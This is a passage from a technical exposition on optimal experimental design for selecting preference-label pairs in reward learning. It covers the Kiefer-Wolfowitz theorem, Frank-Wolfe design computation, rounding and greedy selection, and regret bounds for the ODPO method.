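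The design therefore minimises an upper bound on regret rather than regret itself. In the running example with the 50/50 split, the bound on expected regret is 0.2, about eight times the exact value of 0.024. Part of the difference comes from covering all prompts at once, including whichever one turns out worst after the labels arrive. The rest comes from treating the error as if it always pointed in the most harmful direction. The bound is too high by the same factor for all three splits, so it still ranks them correctly. This is not guaranteed with more responses per prompt.

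The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is loose with a realistic number of features. For 768 features, 100,000 pairs and a G-optimal design, it shows that the regret is at most about 800 σ/√T with 95% probability. With σ = 1 and T = 100,000 labels, this is about 2.5, but the limits on θ and the features already cap the regret at 2. Bounding each pair's error separately and adding up the failure probabilities gives a much tighter bound of about 153 σ/√T. This bound also depends on the design only through the largest variance factor, so the recommended design stays the same.

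Wagenmaker, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2020), in *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits*, consider both kinds of bound wasteful because they ignore the geometry of the options. If many pairs have nearly the same difference vector, their errors are nearly equal, and counting them separately exaggerates the risk. They instead use the Gaussian width, here the expected size of the largest error over the whole set. The largest variance factor then appears only in an extra term for the chance of an unlucky sample, so a design that minimises their bound need not be G-optimal. They study cumulative regret, but their bound on the errors applies to any allocation fixed in advance.

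### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

A G-optimal design minimizes the uncertainty of the least accurately estimated pair. A D-optimal design instead maximizes the determinant of V, which minimizes the volume of the ellipsoid of reward parameters around the estimate that are compatible with the data. Sadeghi and colleagues describe this as shrinking the ellipsoid in all directions. D-optimality seems closer to an average-case criterion, because small uncertainties in some directions can offset a large one in another.

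Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that the two criteria lead to the same designs. Suppose that the difference vectors in the pool span all d dimensions. Then the following statements about a design π are equivalent:

- π maximises the determinant of V(π), so it is D-optimal.
- π minimises the largest variance factor, so it is G-optimal.
- The largest variance factor under π is exactly d.

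There is also always an optimal design that uses at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs.

The proof begins with an average. If we weight each variance factor by the pair's share of the budget, we get

Σ π(b) bᵀ V⁻¹ b = trace(V⁻¹ Σ π(b) b bᵀ) = trace(I) = d

In the running example, the average variance factor, weighted by each split's proportions, is d = 2 for both the 90/10 split (0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2) and the 75/25 split (0.75 × 1.33 + 0.25 × 4 = 2). A maximum cannot be smaller than an average, so no design can bring the largest variance factor below d.

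A D-optimal design reaches this limit. Start from such a design and move a small share α of the budget to some pair b, reducing all other shares in proportion. The information matrix becomes (1 − α)V + α b bᵀ, and at α = 0 the logarithm of its determinant changes at the rate

trace(V⁻¹(b bᵀ − V)) = bᵀ V⁻¹ b − d

This rate cannot be positive, because the determinant is already as large as possible. Every variance factor is therefore at most d, which makes the design G-optimal.

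The converse also holds. A D-optimal design exists and its largest variance factor is d, so the largest variance factor of any G-optimal design must also equal d. Moving budget from a G-optimal design to any single pair or mixture of pairs then cannot increase the determinant to first order. Because the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the shares, a design that no small change can improve is the best overall. Every G-optimal design is therefore also D-optimal.

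In an optimal design, no variance factor exceeds d and the weighted average of these factors is d, so every pair that receives labels has a variance factor of exactly d. No pair receives more than 1/d of the labels, a result Sagnol (2014) gives as an exercise in *Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality*. With 4,096 features and 10,000 labels, this allows at most two or three labels per pair. If an optimal design uses exactly d pairs, they all get equal shares. In the running example, this means a 50/50 split regardless of how many prompts are common.

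The limit on the number of pairs comes from counting the entries of the information matrix. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, so if a design uses more pairs than this, some of their matrices b bᵀ are redundant. One can then shift budget among the pairs without changing V until one of them gets no labels, and repeat this until at most d(d+1)/2 remain. The limit is high for large embeddings, at 295,296 pairs for 768 features and about 8.4 million for 4,096, while Scheid and colleagues put the number of labelled pairs in usual datasets at around 1,000 to 100,000. Nearly optimal designs can use far fewer pairs than the limit.

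### What the theorem is useful for

The smallest possible value is d for any pool that spans the feature space, regardless of the pool's size. With linear rewards and Gaussian noise, this gives a bound of σd/√T on the expected regret. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) notes that the corresponding value may be much larger for logistic labels, where the information also depends on θ.

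The theorem also provides a way to test whether a design is good enough without knowing the optimal one. The test is to divide the design's largest variance factor by d. If the result is 1.1, the largest standard deviation is only about 5% above the lowest achievable one. Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommend using both criteria together, by guessing the form of the solution, maximising the determinant within that form, and then checking whether the largest variance factor equals d.

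This works only if the shares can take any value between zero and one. Kiefer and Wolfowitz explain that the best whole-number allocations are often hard to find, depend on the number of observations and differ between the two criteria. *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) notes that the design problem is convex in shares but NP-hard in whole numbers. Rounding the optimal shares makes the design only slightly worse when there are many labels for each pair in it, but with large embeddings there often aren't.

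Kiefer and Wolfowitz also allow infinite pools of options, as long as the options' feature vectors form a compact set. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses this general version to analyze a "preferential optimal design".

### The smallest ellipsoid around the pool

The theorem has a geometric interpretation. Each difference vector in the pool is a point, and so is its opposite, since the order of the two responses is arbitrary. For an optimal design, the vectors b with bᵀ V⁻¹ b ≤ d form the smallest-volume ellipsoid centred at zero that contains all these points. The points for every pair that receives labels lie on its surface.

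In the running example, this ellipsoid is the unit circle, which passes through (1,0) and (0,1). Suppose we add a prompt with the difference vector (0.6, 0.6). This point has length 0.85 and lies inside the circle, so the 50/50 split is still optimal and the new prompt gets no labels. Its variance factor is 1.44, which is already below 2.

If the new vector is (1,1) instead, it lies outside the circle, and its variance factor under the 50/50 split is 4. The ellipse has to stretch to cover it, and the optimal design gives a third of the labels to each of the three directions. All three variance factors then equal 2, which confirms that the design is optimal. It uses three pairs, the most the theorem requires for d = 2.

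So one prompt out of 101 can receive a third of the budget. The ellipsoid depends on where the outermost points are, not on how many points lie in each place, so adding a million copies of the common prompts would not change the G-optimal design.

### When the labelled pairs differ from the pairs that matter

The theorem assumes that the model will be judged on the same pairs that are available for labelling. But users may send prompts that the developer did not have when collecting labels, and training may make the language model produce responses unlike those in the pool. Privacy or safety rules may also prevent annotators from seeing some prompts.

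The design problem then has two sets of pairs. The designer chooses shares only for pairs in the labelling set L, but the largest variance factor is taken over the evaluation set E:

minimise over designs π on L: max over b in E of bᵀ V(π)⁻¹ b

The Cauchy-Schwarz argument still works, because it only requires the difference between the best and the chosen response to belong to E. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem no longer applies, so the optimal value can be above or below d. A D-optimal design for L may therefore be a poor choice.

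For example, suppose annotators label the usual pairs (1,0) and (0,1), but the model will be judged on (1,0) and (0,3). The variance factors are 1/p and 9/(1 − p), so the split that minimizes the larger one gives 10% of the labels to the common direction and 90% to the rare one. Both variance factors are then 10, five times the number of dimensions. The D-optimal design for the labelled pairs is still 50/50, and its largest variance factor on the evaluation set is 18.

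If the evaluation set contains a direction that no labelled pair covers, the variance factor is infinite. Scheid and colleagues give an example in which prompts arrive one at a time and each receives one label. On every prompt but the last, the responses differ only in the first feature. On the last prompt, they differ only in the second, which is the only feature that affects the reward. The regret then stays above a positive constant however many prompts come before. Selecting pairs differently cannot help, because no earlier prompt has responses that differ in the second feature.

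Separate sets also appear when annotators rate single responses, because the plug-in rule depends on differences between responses. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014) uses the triangle inequality, which bounds the standard deviation of a difference by the sum of the two standard deviations. If a G-optimal design for single responses keeps every variance factor at or below d, every difference has a variance factor of at most 4d. Optimising for the differences directly can give a lower value.

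A designer who can't list the evaluation pairs could use E-optimality, which Sadeghi and colleagues describe as guarding against the worst variance over all directions of length one. But the resulting design again depends on the features' units. In the running example, the E-optimal split is 50/50, but multiplying the second feature by 10 changes it to about 99/1, because each rare pair then gives much more information about its coordinate. Naming even a rough set of evaluation pairs avoids this dependence, because their difference vectors rescale with the features.

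For any finite evaluation set that the labelled pairs can cover, the worst-case design also minimises a weighted average of the evaluation pairs' variance factors, for some choice of weights. In the example with (1,0) and (0,3), these weights are 10% and 90%. When the evaluation pairs are the same as the labelled pairs, the optimal labelling shares can serve as the weights. The 50/50 split is therefore also the best average-case design for a developer who expects equal numbers of common and rare prompts.

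## How is the worst-case design computed?

The easiest way to find a G-optimal design is to maximise log det V(π), which leads to the same designs by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. This function is smooth and concave, whereas the largest variance factor has a kink wherever two pairs tie for the largest. The usual method is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which statisticians know as the Fedorov-Wynn algorithm. It repeatedly moves part of the budget to the pair whose reward difference the current design would estimate least accurately. Scheid and colleagues use it to choose their pairs.

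### The algorithm

Start from any design with an invertible information matrix, choose a tolerance ε, and repeat these steps:

1. Compute the variance factor bᵀ V(π)⁻¹ b of every pair in the pool.
2. Find the pair with the largest variance factor, and call this value g.
3. If g is at most (1 + ε)d, stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply every share by 1 − γ and give the freed share γ to the pair from step 2.

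As in the proof of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, moving budget to b changes log det V at the rate bᵀ V⁻¹ b − d. log det V therefore increases fastest when budget moves to the pair with the largest variance factor, bᵀ V⁻¹ b.

To find the best γ, note that the new information matrix is (1 − γ)V + γ b bᵀ. Its determinant is

det V · (1 − γ)^(d−1) · (1 + γ(g − 1))

A larger γ helps the chosen pair but takes labels from all the others. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

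(g − 1) / (1 + γ(g − 1)) = (d − 1) / (1 − γ)

and therefore

γ = (g/d − 1) / (g − 1)

This is zero when g = d and rises toward 1/d as g grows, so no step moves more than 1/d of the budget. After the step, the chosen pair's variance factor is exactly d.

In the running example, the 90/10 split has variance factors of 1.11 and 10, so g = 10 and γ = (5 − 1)/9 = 4/9. The common share becomes 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, and the rare share becomes 0.1 × 5/9 + 4/9 = 0.5. Both variance factors are now 2, which equals d, so the algorithm stops after one step.

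It usually takes more steps than this. Suppose we add the difference vector (1,1) to the pool, as before, and start from 90/10 with no labels for the new pair:

| Steps taken | Shares for (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Variance factors | g/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1.11, 10, 11.1 | 5.56 |
| 1 | 0.49, 0.05, 0.45 | 1.84, 3.44, 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 1.96, 2.00, 2.05 | 1.02 |
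| 3 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.98, 2.02, 2.00 | 1.01 |

The algorithm quickly gets close to the optimal shares of one third each and then makes ever smaller corrections.

### Why the stopping rule works

The computation stops once g is at most (1 + ε)d. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, g can never fall below d, so the resulting design is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best one.

The same test shows that the determinant is nearly as large as possible. Let V* be the information matrix of an optimal design. Averaging the current variance factors with the optimal shares gives trace(V⁻¹V*), which is at most g because no average exceeds the maximum. The geometric mean of a matrix's eigenvalues is at most their arithmetic mean, so

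(det V* / det V)^(1/d) ≤ trace(V⁻¹V*) / d ≤ g/d

Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a design with g = (1 + ε)d needs at most 1 + ε times as many labels as the optimal design for the same worst-case accuracy. Scheid and colleagues state their main bound for ε = 1/2, which allows the largest standard deviation to be up to 22% above the minimum. On a $500,000 labelling contract like the one Lambert describes, this could waste up to a third of the money. Running the algorithm until ε = 0.05 usually costs much less than that.

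With a separate evaluation set, the comparison with d no longer applies. But the largest variance factor is still a convex function of the shares, so a general convex solver can minimise it for pools of moderate size.

### Where to start, and how many steps it takes

Scheid and colleagues start by giving every pair in the pool an equal share, which makes the matrix invertible whenever the pool spans the feature space. The drawback is that every pair stays in the design, because the algorithm shrinks old shares without ever setting them to zero. If the designer then rounds each pair's number of labels up, every pair gets at least one label.

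Suppose we list the 100 prompts of the running example separately and plan for 100 labels. Starting from equal shares of 0.01, one step raises a single rare prompt to 0.45 and lowers the other 99 to about 0.0056 each. This design is optimal, but rounding up gives 45 labels to that prompt and one to each of the others, which makes 144 labels instead of 100. If we start with only one common and one rare prompt, each gets 50 labels and the total stays at 100.

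A small starting set is therefore better. One way to build it is to take the longest difference vector, then the one furthest from the line through the first, then the one furthest from the plane through both, and so on until d pairs span the space. Each step after that adds at most one new pair.

*Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* cites a result by Todd that 4d(log log d + 21/2) steps, from a suitable starting point, are enough to find a near-optimal design that uses few options. Here d is the number of features, so the formula gives about 38,000 steps for 768 features and 207,000 for 4,096. The number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the pool.

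### The cost of a step

Computing every variance factor from scratch takes about Ld² multiplications for a pool of L pairs, or 59 billion for 100,000 pairs with 768 features. Later steps can be much cheaper, because adding one pair changes V⁻¹ in a simple way. If the algorithm has just moved a share γ to b, the new variance factor of any other pair c is

[cᵀ V⁻¹ c − γ(d/g)(cᵀ V⁻¹ b)²] / (1 − γ)

where V is the old matrix. The vector V⁻¹b is the same for all pairs, so updating the whole pool takes only about Ld multiplications, or 77 million here. Rounding errors build up, so it makes sense to recompute everything from scratch now and then.

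Computing the features takes far more arithmetic than computing the design from them, so a developer who already has the embeddings has done most of the computing. With 4,096 features and 100,000 pairs, 207,000 steps of the design computation take roughly 10¹⁴ multiplications. Running a language model with 8 billion parameters over 200,000 responses of 500 tokens each takes nearly 10¹⁸.

For smaller pools, a designer can use a general package for convex optimisation instead of the special algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues use one such package, CVXPY, and report that computing time grows roughly linearly with the number of prompts.

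### When the features do not span the space

If the difference vectors don't span the feature space, V is singular and the variance factors are undefined. This always happens when the pool has fewer pairs than features. One remedy is to rewrite the difference vectors in coordinates for the subspace they span and replace d with that subspace's dimension, r. This loses nothing for the pairs in the pool, because their reward differences don't depend on the part of θ orthogonal to the subspace.

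The design cannot help when the pool's difference vectors are all linearly independent. If a pool has 1,000 such vectors and 4,096 features, then r = 1,000 and the optimal design gives every pair an equal share. For the design to help, the pool needs considerably more pairs than features, which the designer can achieve by adding pairs or using fewer features.

The other remedy is regularisation, which adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to V. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, do this to keep their starting matrix invertible. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) shows that, for any positive λ and any set of options, even one that does not span the space, some design keeps all the regularised variance factors at or below d. For a finite set, a polynomial-time algorithm can find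 a design that keeps them below 2d.

However, the stopping rule is meaningless if λ is too large. With λ = 1, the regularised variance factors under the 90/10 split are 1/1.9 and 1/1.1. Both are below 2, so the algorithm would stop immediately and leave the split at 90/10. With a budget of T labels, adding λ to V(π) has the same effect as adding λT labels in every direction, because the shares in V(π) sum to one. Scheid and colleagues instead add 1/d to the matrix that counts whole labels, where this addition is negligible next to thousands of labels.

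### From shares to whole labels

Each pair must receive a whole number of labels, so fractional allocations have to be rounded. Rounding every allocation up adds less than one label per pair in the design, so a design with at most d(d+1)/2 pairs needs at most d(d+1)/2 extra labels.

To stay within a fixed budget, the designer can set these labels aside beforehand. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, do so in a study of how to share resources such as electricity among people who report their preferences through comparisons. From a budget of K labels they subtract d(d+1)/2, multiply the optimal shares by the remainder and round up. If V_K is the sum of b bᵀ over all the labels they collect, then

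max over b of bᵀ V_K⁻¹ b ≤ d / (K − d(d+1)/2)

Without rounding, the right-hand side would be d/K. For the pool with three directions and 100 labels, the method reserves three labels and gives each direction a third of the other 97, rounded up to 33. This leaves one label unused, and the bound rises only from 2/100 to 2/97.

With 768 features or more, this reserve would exceed most labelling budgets. But the argument requires only one reserved label for each pair the design uses. If a nearly optimal design uses 5,000 pairs and the budget is 100,000 labels, rounding raises the variance bound by about 5%.

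Drawing pairs at random according to their shares avoids rounding, but it can leave some directions uncovered. Suppose an optimal design spreads 4,000 labels evenly over 768 pairs, one for each dimension. Random draws would miss about four of these pairs on average, and no other pair could supply the missing information. Rounding would instead give each pair five or six labels.

### Repeated labels or distinct pairs

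The optimal design often assigns many labels to the same pair. With 1,000 labels, the 50/50 split gives each of the ten rare prompts 50 labels. A developer may prefer to have each pair labelled only once, or by at most five people.

Such limits change the best design. If annotators label each prompt in the running example at most once, a budget of 100 labels forces the 90/10 split. If they can label each prompt up to five times, the ten rare prompts can receive 50 labels, which makes the 50/50 split possible again. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that allowing repeats is the same as making several copies of each option and choosing distinct copies, so the two versions of the problem are closely related.

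Chen and Biros (2025), in *Extensions of the Regret-Minimization Algorithm for Optimal Design*, study how to choose distinct examples for training a classifier. They first solve the problem with fractional weights, then pick whole examples one at a time, trying to maximise coverage of the least covered direction. The method needs about d/ε² examples to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best set, where d is the number of features, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. For 768 features, this is about 3,000 examples for ε = 0.5 and 77,000 for ε = 0.1. They prove a guarantee of the same order for ridge regression, which uses the regularised matrix.

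### Choosing pairs greedily

A simpler approach skips fractional shares and adds one label at a time, always to the pair that increases the determinant most. Since

det(V + b bᵀ) = det V · (1 + bᵀ V⁻¹ b)

this is again the pair with the largest variance factor. Greedy selection therefore picks pairs by the same rule as Frank-Wolfe, but it adds one whole label instead of computing the best step.

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) greedily choose comparisons from batches of trajectories, with repeats allowed. The matrix V starts as λ times the identity, with λ greater than one. Each new label then adds less to log det V than it would have added earlier. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible log det V.

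This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to a logarithm. In the running example, with λ just above one and 1,000 labels, the best log det V is about 12.4. Reaching 63% of that takes only about 100 labels, split evenly, so a method could waste the other 900 and still meet the guarantee. Greedy selection actually alternates between the two directions and splits the 1,000 labels evenly.

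Greedy selection also works well for later batches, because it can start from the labels a developer already has. If an earlier batch of 100 labels followed the 90/10 split, greedy selection assigns all of the next 80 labels to rare prompts.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also stop early once the determinant is as large as it would be if annotators labelled every collected pair once. Ignoring regularisation, labelling all 100 prompts once gives a determinant of 90 × 10 = 900. Thirty labels in each direction, 60 in total, give the same determinant. This raises the number of labels in the rare direction from 10 to 30 but reduces the number in the common direction from 90 to 30.

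### Pools too large to search

Some pools are too large to search at every step. Thekumparampil and colleagues study annotators who rank several answers at once, and a question with 100 answers has 161,700 possible groups of three and about 17 trillion groups of ten. The information from a ranking depends on all the pairs within the group, so the quantity to maximise is the sum of the pairs' variance factors.

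DopeWolfe, a randomised Frank-Wolfe algorithm, draws a random sample of groups at each step and searches only this sample. It computes the variance factor of each pair of answers once, then adds up the stored values for each group. The simple formula for γ no longer applies, because a group contributes several difference vectors, so the algorithm uses golden-section search, which repeatedly narrows the interval that contains the best γ. It also updates V⁻¹ instead of inverting the new matrix each time.

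Running 1,000 steps on the 161,700 groups of three, with 100 features, took 1,647 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. About 100 steps, which took 165 seconds, were typically enough for similar performance. These times are encouraging, but a typical language model embedding has thousands of features.

Searching a sample of R out of M groups makes each step faster, but it raises the bound on the number of steps by a factor of M/R, which in theory cancels the saving. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the sample contains the best group. Thekumparampil and colleagues did not see this slowdown in their experiments, presumably because many groups are nearly as good as the best one.

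Random sampling can neglect pairs that cover rare directions, which a worst-case design should protect. Suppose only one pair in a million covers some feature, and each step samples 1,000 pairs. The algorithm will then see this pair about once in 1,000 steps, and the pair's share of the design cannot grow in between. The designer also cannot certify the design from the largest variance factor in a sample, since a pair outside the sample may have a larger one. If computing resources allow, the designer should search the whole pool at least once before stopping.

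### Finding the worst pair without a list

If the pool is infinite or has a combinatorial structure, the algorithm cannot find the largest variance factor by checking every member. It has to maximise a convex quadratic function, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe as NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They consider the method of Zhan and colleagues, which searches over pairs of policies, intractable for this reason. The same difficulty arises in *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (2020), where each option is a combination of basic actions, so the paper approximates the G-optimal design.

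Maximising a linear function wᵀb is often much easier. A procedure that does this for any given w is called a linear oracle. Landolt and colleagues cite Hazan and Karnin's result that about d² log d calls to such an oracle are enough to find d options whose design is within a factor of order √d of the optimum.

To see where such a factor can come from, suppose there are d difference vectors such that every other difference vector is a combination of them with coefficients between −C and C. If each of the d pairs gets an equal share of the comparisons, the variance factor of a combination is d times the sum of its squared coefficients, which is at most C²d². The optimal worst-case variance factor is d, so the largest standard deviation is at most C√d times the optimum. *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (2022) similarly uses a small representative basis for exploration when there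 are too many actions to try.

For 768 features, √d is about 28, and offsetting a standard deviation 28 times too large would take 768 times as many labels. The factor of √d is only a worst-case bound, but it makes such a basis more attractive as a starting point for Frank-Wolfe than as a final design. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) presents an algorithm that solves a closely related problem at each step, but leaves open whether linear oracles can make the algorithm efficient for continuous sets of actions.

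A developer with a fixed pool of generated responses avoids this difficulty. With 100,000 prompts and 16 responses each, there are 12 million pairs, which is a lot to search at every step but few enough to check one by one.

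## What is guaranteed when the labels are comparisons, and could another method do better?

The designs so far ignore the factor σ(θᵀb)(1 − σ(θᵀb)) in the information from a Bradley-Terry label, because it depends on the unknown reward. Ignoring it does little harm when all reward gaps are small, but can do a lot of harm when some are large. For small gaps, Scheid and colleagues proved that the regret of a worst-case design falls like d/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no method has a better rate in every pool. But the constants in these bounds are too loose to use for planning a labelling budget.

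### How much a vote reveals

The table shows how quickly this information factor falls from its maximum at a tie:

| Reward gap | Votes for the better response | Information factor | Labels needed to match one label at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 101 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

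If θ and all features have length at most one, no gap can exceed 2, so every label has a factor between 0.105 and 0.25. To reach the same largest variance, a G-optimal design that ignores θ therefore needs at most 2.4 times as many labels as a design made by someone who knows θ. This bound holds because knowing θ cannot raise a label's factor above 0.25 or bring the largest variance factor below d.

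If θ can have length 3, gaps can reach 6, and the same argument allows a factor of 101. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) write κ for the inverse of the smallest information factor. When rewards lie between −S and S, κ grows roughly like e^(2S) and exceeds 22,000 at S = 5.

Low information does no harm on a pair with an obvious winner. If the gap is 6, then 500 labels contain on average about one vote for the worse response, and the plug-in rule will almost certainly choose correctly. But low information can cause errors on other pairs whose estimates depend on the exact size of that gap.

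In the running example, the extra difference vector (0.6, 0.6) gets no labels under the 50/50 split. If θ is (0.7, −0.7), the extra pair is tied, and the variance of its estimated reward difference is about 6.5/n. Spending all n labels on the extra pair would give 4/n, so the 50/50 split does reasonably well. If θ is (6, −6), the extra pair is still tied, but the variance rises to about 584/n. This is because nearly all annotators agree about the two labelled pairs. Their votes show which response is better but give little information about the size of the margin, and the extra pair is tied only if the two margins are equal in size.

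### Designs tuned to a guessed parameter

A developer with a rough estimate of θ can restore the missing factor, p(1 − p). *Reviving The Classics* takes the predicted vote shares p̂ from the current reward model, weights each matrix b bᵀ by p̂(1 − p̂), and selects the batch whose weighted sum has the largest determinant. The weight is small for lopsided pairs, which the paper compares to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result shows little about the strength of either.

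In the example with three pairs, how much a correct guess helps depends on the size of the gaps. For θ = (0.7, −0.7), the D-optimal design with the true weights still splits the labels 50/50 between the other two pairs and gives the extra pair none. For θ = (6, −6), it moves half of the labels to the extra pair and cuts the variance there from 584/n to 8/n. If the guess is (6, −6) but all three pairs are close to ties, the largest variance factor is 2.8 instead of 2.

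The weights also mean that a D-optimal design no longer necessarily minimises the largest variance of a reward difference. Suppose a pool has only the pairs (1,0) and (0,1), with a near-tie on one and a reward gap of 6 on the other. The D-optimal split is 50/50 whatever the weights are. Minimising the larger variance means making the two equal, which takes 99% of the labels for the lopsided pair, although its winner is obvious after a few. Minimising regret would instead mean giving most labels to the near-tie. A tuned design therefore needs both a good guess and a criterion that reflects the final choice.

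Han and colleagues cite classical work by Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008) in which the best comparisons for a Bradley-Terry model can depend strongly on the unknown rewards, so choosing them requires a guess at those rewards. Exploratory rounds can supply the guess, but Mukherjee and colleagues point out that one earlier method needs at least 6,536 of them in a problem with only three features.

They also compared the two approaches in a simulation with 36 features and 500 labels. Their own design ignores θ. The tuned designs used that design for the first 100 to 400 labels, then estimated θ and used the estimate to choose the rest. The largest prediction error was 15.8 for the design without θ, 19.8 for the tuned design that switched after 400 labels, and 100.4 for the one that switched after 100. A design that used the true θ reached 9.2, so knowing θ would have reduced the error, but the estimates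 were too poor to do so. The differences in ranking quality were much smaller, and the tuned designs that switched after 300 or 400 labels did about as well as the design without θ.

### ODPO, from the pool to the chosen response

Scheid and colleagues call their method ODPO. It takes a pool of prompts with several responses each, a budget of T labels and a tolerance ε, and works as follows:

1. Compute the features of every response and the difference vector of every pair of responses to the same prompt.
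2. Run Frank-Wolfe until the largest variance factor is within a factor of 1 + ε of d.
3. Send each pair to annotators Tπ(b) times, rounded up.
4. Fit θ to all the votes at once by logistic regression, with a small penalty on its length.
5. If the estimate is longer than one, replace it with the parameter in the unit ball whose predicted votes match the actual votes most closely.
6. For each prompt, choose the response with the highest estimated reward.

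Step 5 matters most when annotators are nearly unanimous. If all votes on a pair go the same way, logistic regression without a penalty would make the estimated gap infinite. The penalty keeps the estimate finite, and the projection then brings it to a size the designer considers possible.

The guarantee again assumes linear rewards, Bradley-Terry votes, and θ and features of length at most one. It also assumes a budget of at least d² labels.

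The condition on the budget is already hard to meet. It requires about 590,000 labels for 768 features and 16.8 million for 4,096. A budget of 100,000 labels, the upper end of the usual range, is enough for at most 316 features.

### Why regret falls like d/√T

The proof starts from the earlier section's result that regret is at most the estimation error times the square root of the largest variance factor. With T labels from a nearly optimal design, that square root is at most √((1 + ε)d/T). The remaining step is to bound the estimation error when the labels are votes.

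For a given θ, add up the predicted votes along the difference vectors that annotators saw:

H(θ) = λθ + Σ σ(θᵀb) b

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. Logistic regression chooses the θ for which H(θ) equals the same sum with actual votes in place of predicted ones. Because votes are random, the sum with actual votes differs from H at the true θ, and the proof has to convert this difference into an error in θ.

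Between two parameters in the unit ball, all gaps stay between −2 and 2, so by the bound on the information factor, the slope of σ is at least 0.1. The error in θ is therefore at most 10 times the discrepancy in predicted votes, when both are measured relative to the information matrix. The projection can double the discrepancy, which makes the factor 20.

The noise in T votes spreads over d directions and contributes about √d, times the square root of a logarithm. Multiplying by √(d/T) from the design gives d/√T. With ε = 1/2 and λ = 1/d, the full statement is

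expected regret ≤ 30 (d + 2)/√T · √log((4T + 1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√T

This holds for every pool and every θ in the unit ball, and the regret is that of the worst prompt.

For a larger parameter class, κ replaces the 10. If θ could have length 3, κ would be about 405, and the same regret would take roughly 1,600 times as many labels. The argument is pessimistic here because it uses the lowest possible information factor twice. The usual large-sample approximation uses it once, inside a square root, so the standard deviation grows only like √κ.

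### Why no method has a better rate

For the lower bound, Scheid and colleagues construct a case that is hard for every method. It uses the shrinking parameters mentioned earlier, whose coordinates are ±√(d/T), and a single prompt with a response at every corner of a cube, where the coordinates are ±1/√d. The best response has the same signs as θ, so choosing it requires getting all d signs right.

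The proof compares two parameters that differ in a single sign. Each label has a slightly different distribution under the two, and the total difference over T labels is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reflects how easily two distributions can be told apart. The divergence is at most 5, whichever pairs the method selects. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the probabilities of getting this sign wrong under the two parameters therefore add up to at least e⁻⁵/2.

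Averaging over all signs and all corners, at least one θ leads to d e⁻⁵/4 or more wrong signs on average. Each of them costs at least 1/√T, so

regret ≥ d e⁻⁵/(4√T)

The theorem requires d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d². The second condition keeps θ inside the unit ball.

The limit of 5 comes from how much information a single label gives about a sign, so the argument also covers methods that wait for each vote before choosing the next pair. Within a small parameter class, adaptive selection can improve the constant but not the rate.

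### What "optimal up to constants" is worth

With 10 features and a million labels, the upper bound on regret is about 1.3, although regret can never exceed 2. For a single prompt with two responses, tossing a coin keeps the expected regret at or below 1. The formula for the lower bound gives 0.000017, but the theorem requires at least 16 features.

With 16 features, where both theorems apply, the upper bound is 1.95 and the lower bound is 0.000027. Since regret varies inversely with the square root of the number of labels, this 72,000-fold gap corresponds to a factor of about 5 billion in the number of labels. With 768 features, the upper bound stays above 2, and so guarantees nothing, until there are about 2.2 billion labels.

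Working out the hard case directly gives an estimate of where the regret falls between the two bounds. The G-optimal design compares opposite corners of the cube, and with a million labels all gaps are small enough for each label to have an information factor of about 0.25. Each coordinate of θ is then one standard deviation from zero, so its estimate has the wrong sign 16% of the time. Each wrong sign adds 2/√T to the regret. For 16 features, the expected regret is therefore about 0.005, which is 190 times the lower bound and nearly 400 times smaller than the upper bound.

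Some of this slack would be easy to remove. The upper bound's proof assumes twice as much noise in a vote as necessary, and it multiplies by 1.5 where √1.5 would be enough. Correcting both would reduce the upper bound for 16 features from 1.95 to about 0.8. The divergence in the hard case is closer to 2 than to 5, and correcting that would raise the lower bound about twentyfold.

The matching rate means that halving the worst-case regret takes four times as many labels, and that no method can avoid this in every pool. But it does not show that ODPO beats random selection in a given pool. In the hard case, comparing random corners only doubles the variance, because the cube has no rare directions. ODPO's advantage is that its bound also holds in unbalanced pools, where random selection can do far worse.

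The hard case also requires a prompt with 2^d responses, or 65,536 for 16 features. Scheid and colleagues say prompts usually have at most a few dozen. When the pool is small enough to bound each pair's error separately, as in the earlier calculation with 100,000 pairs, the regret grows only as √d times the square root of a logarithm. The dependence on d in both theorems is therefore too pessimistic for realistic pools, and the same design gives a developer a better guarantee.

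### When prompts arrive one at a time

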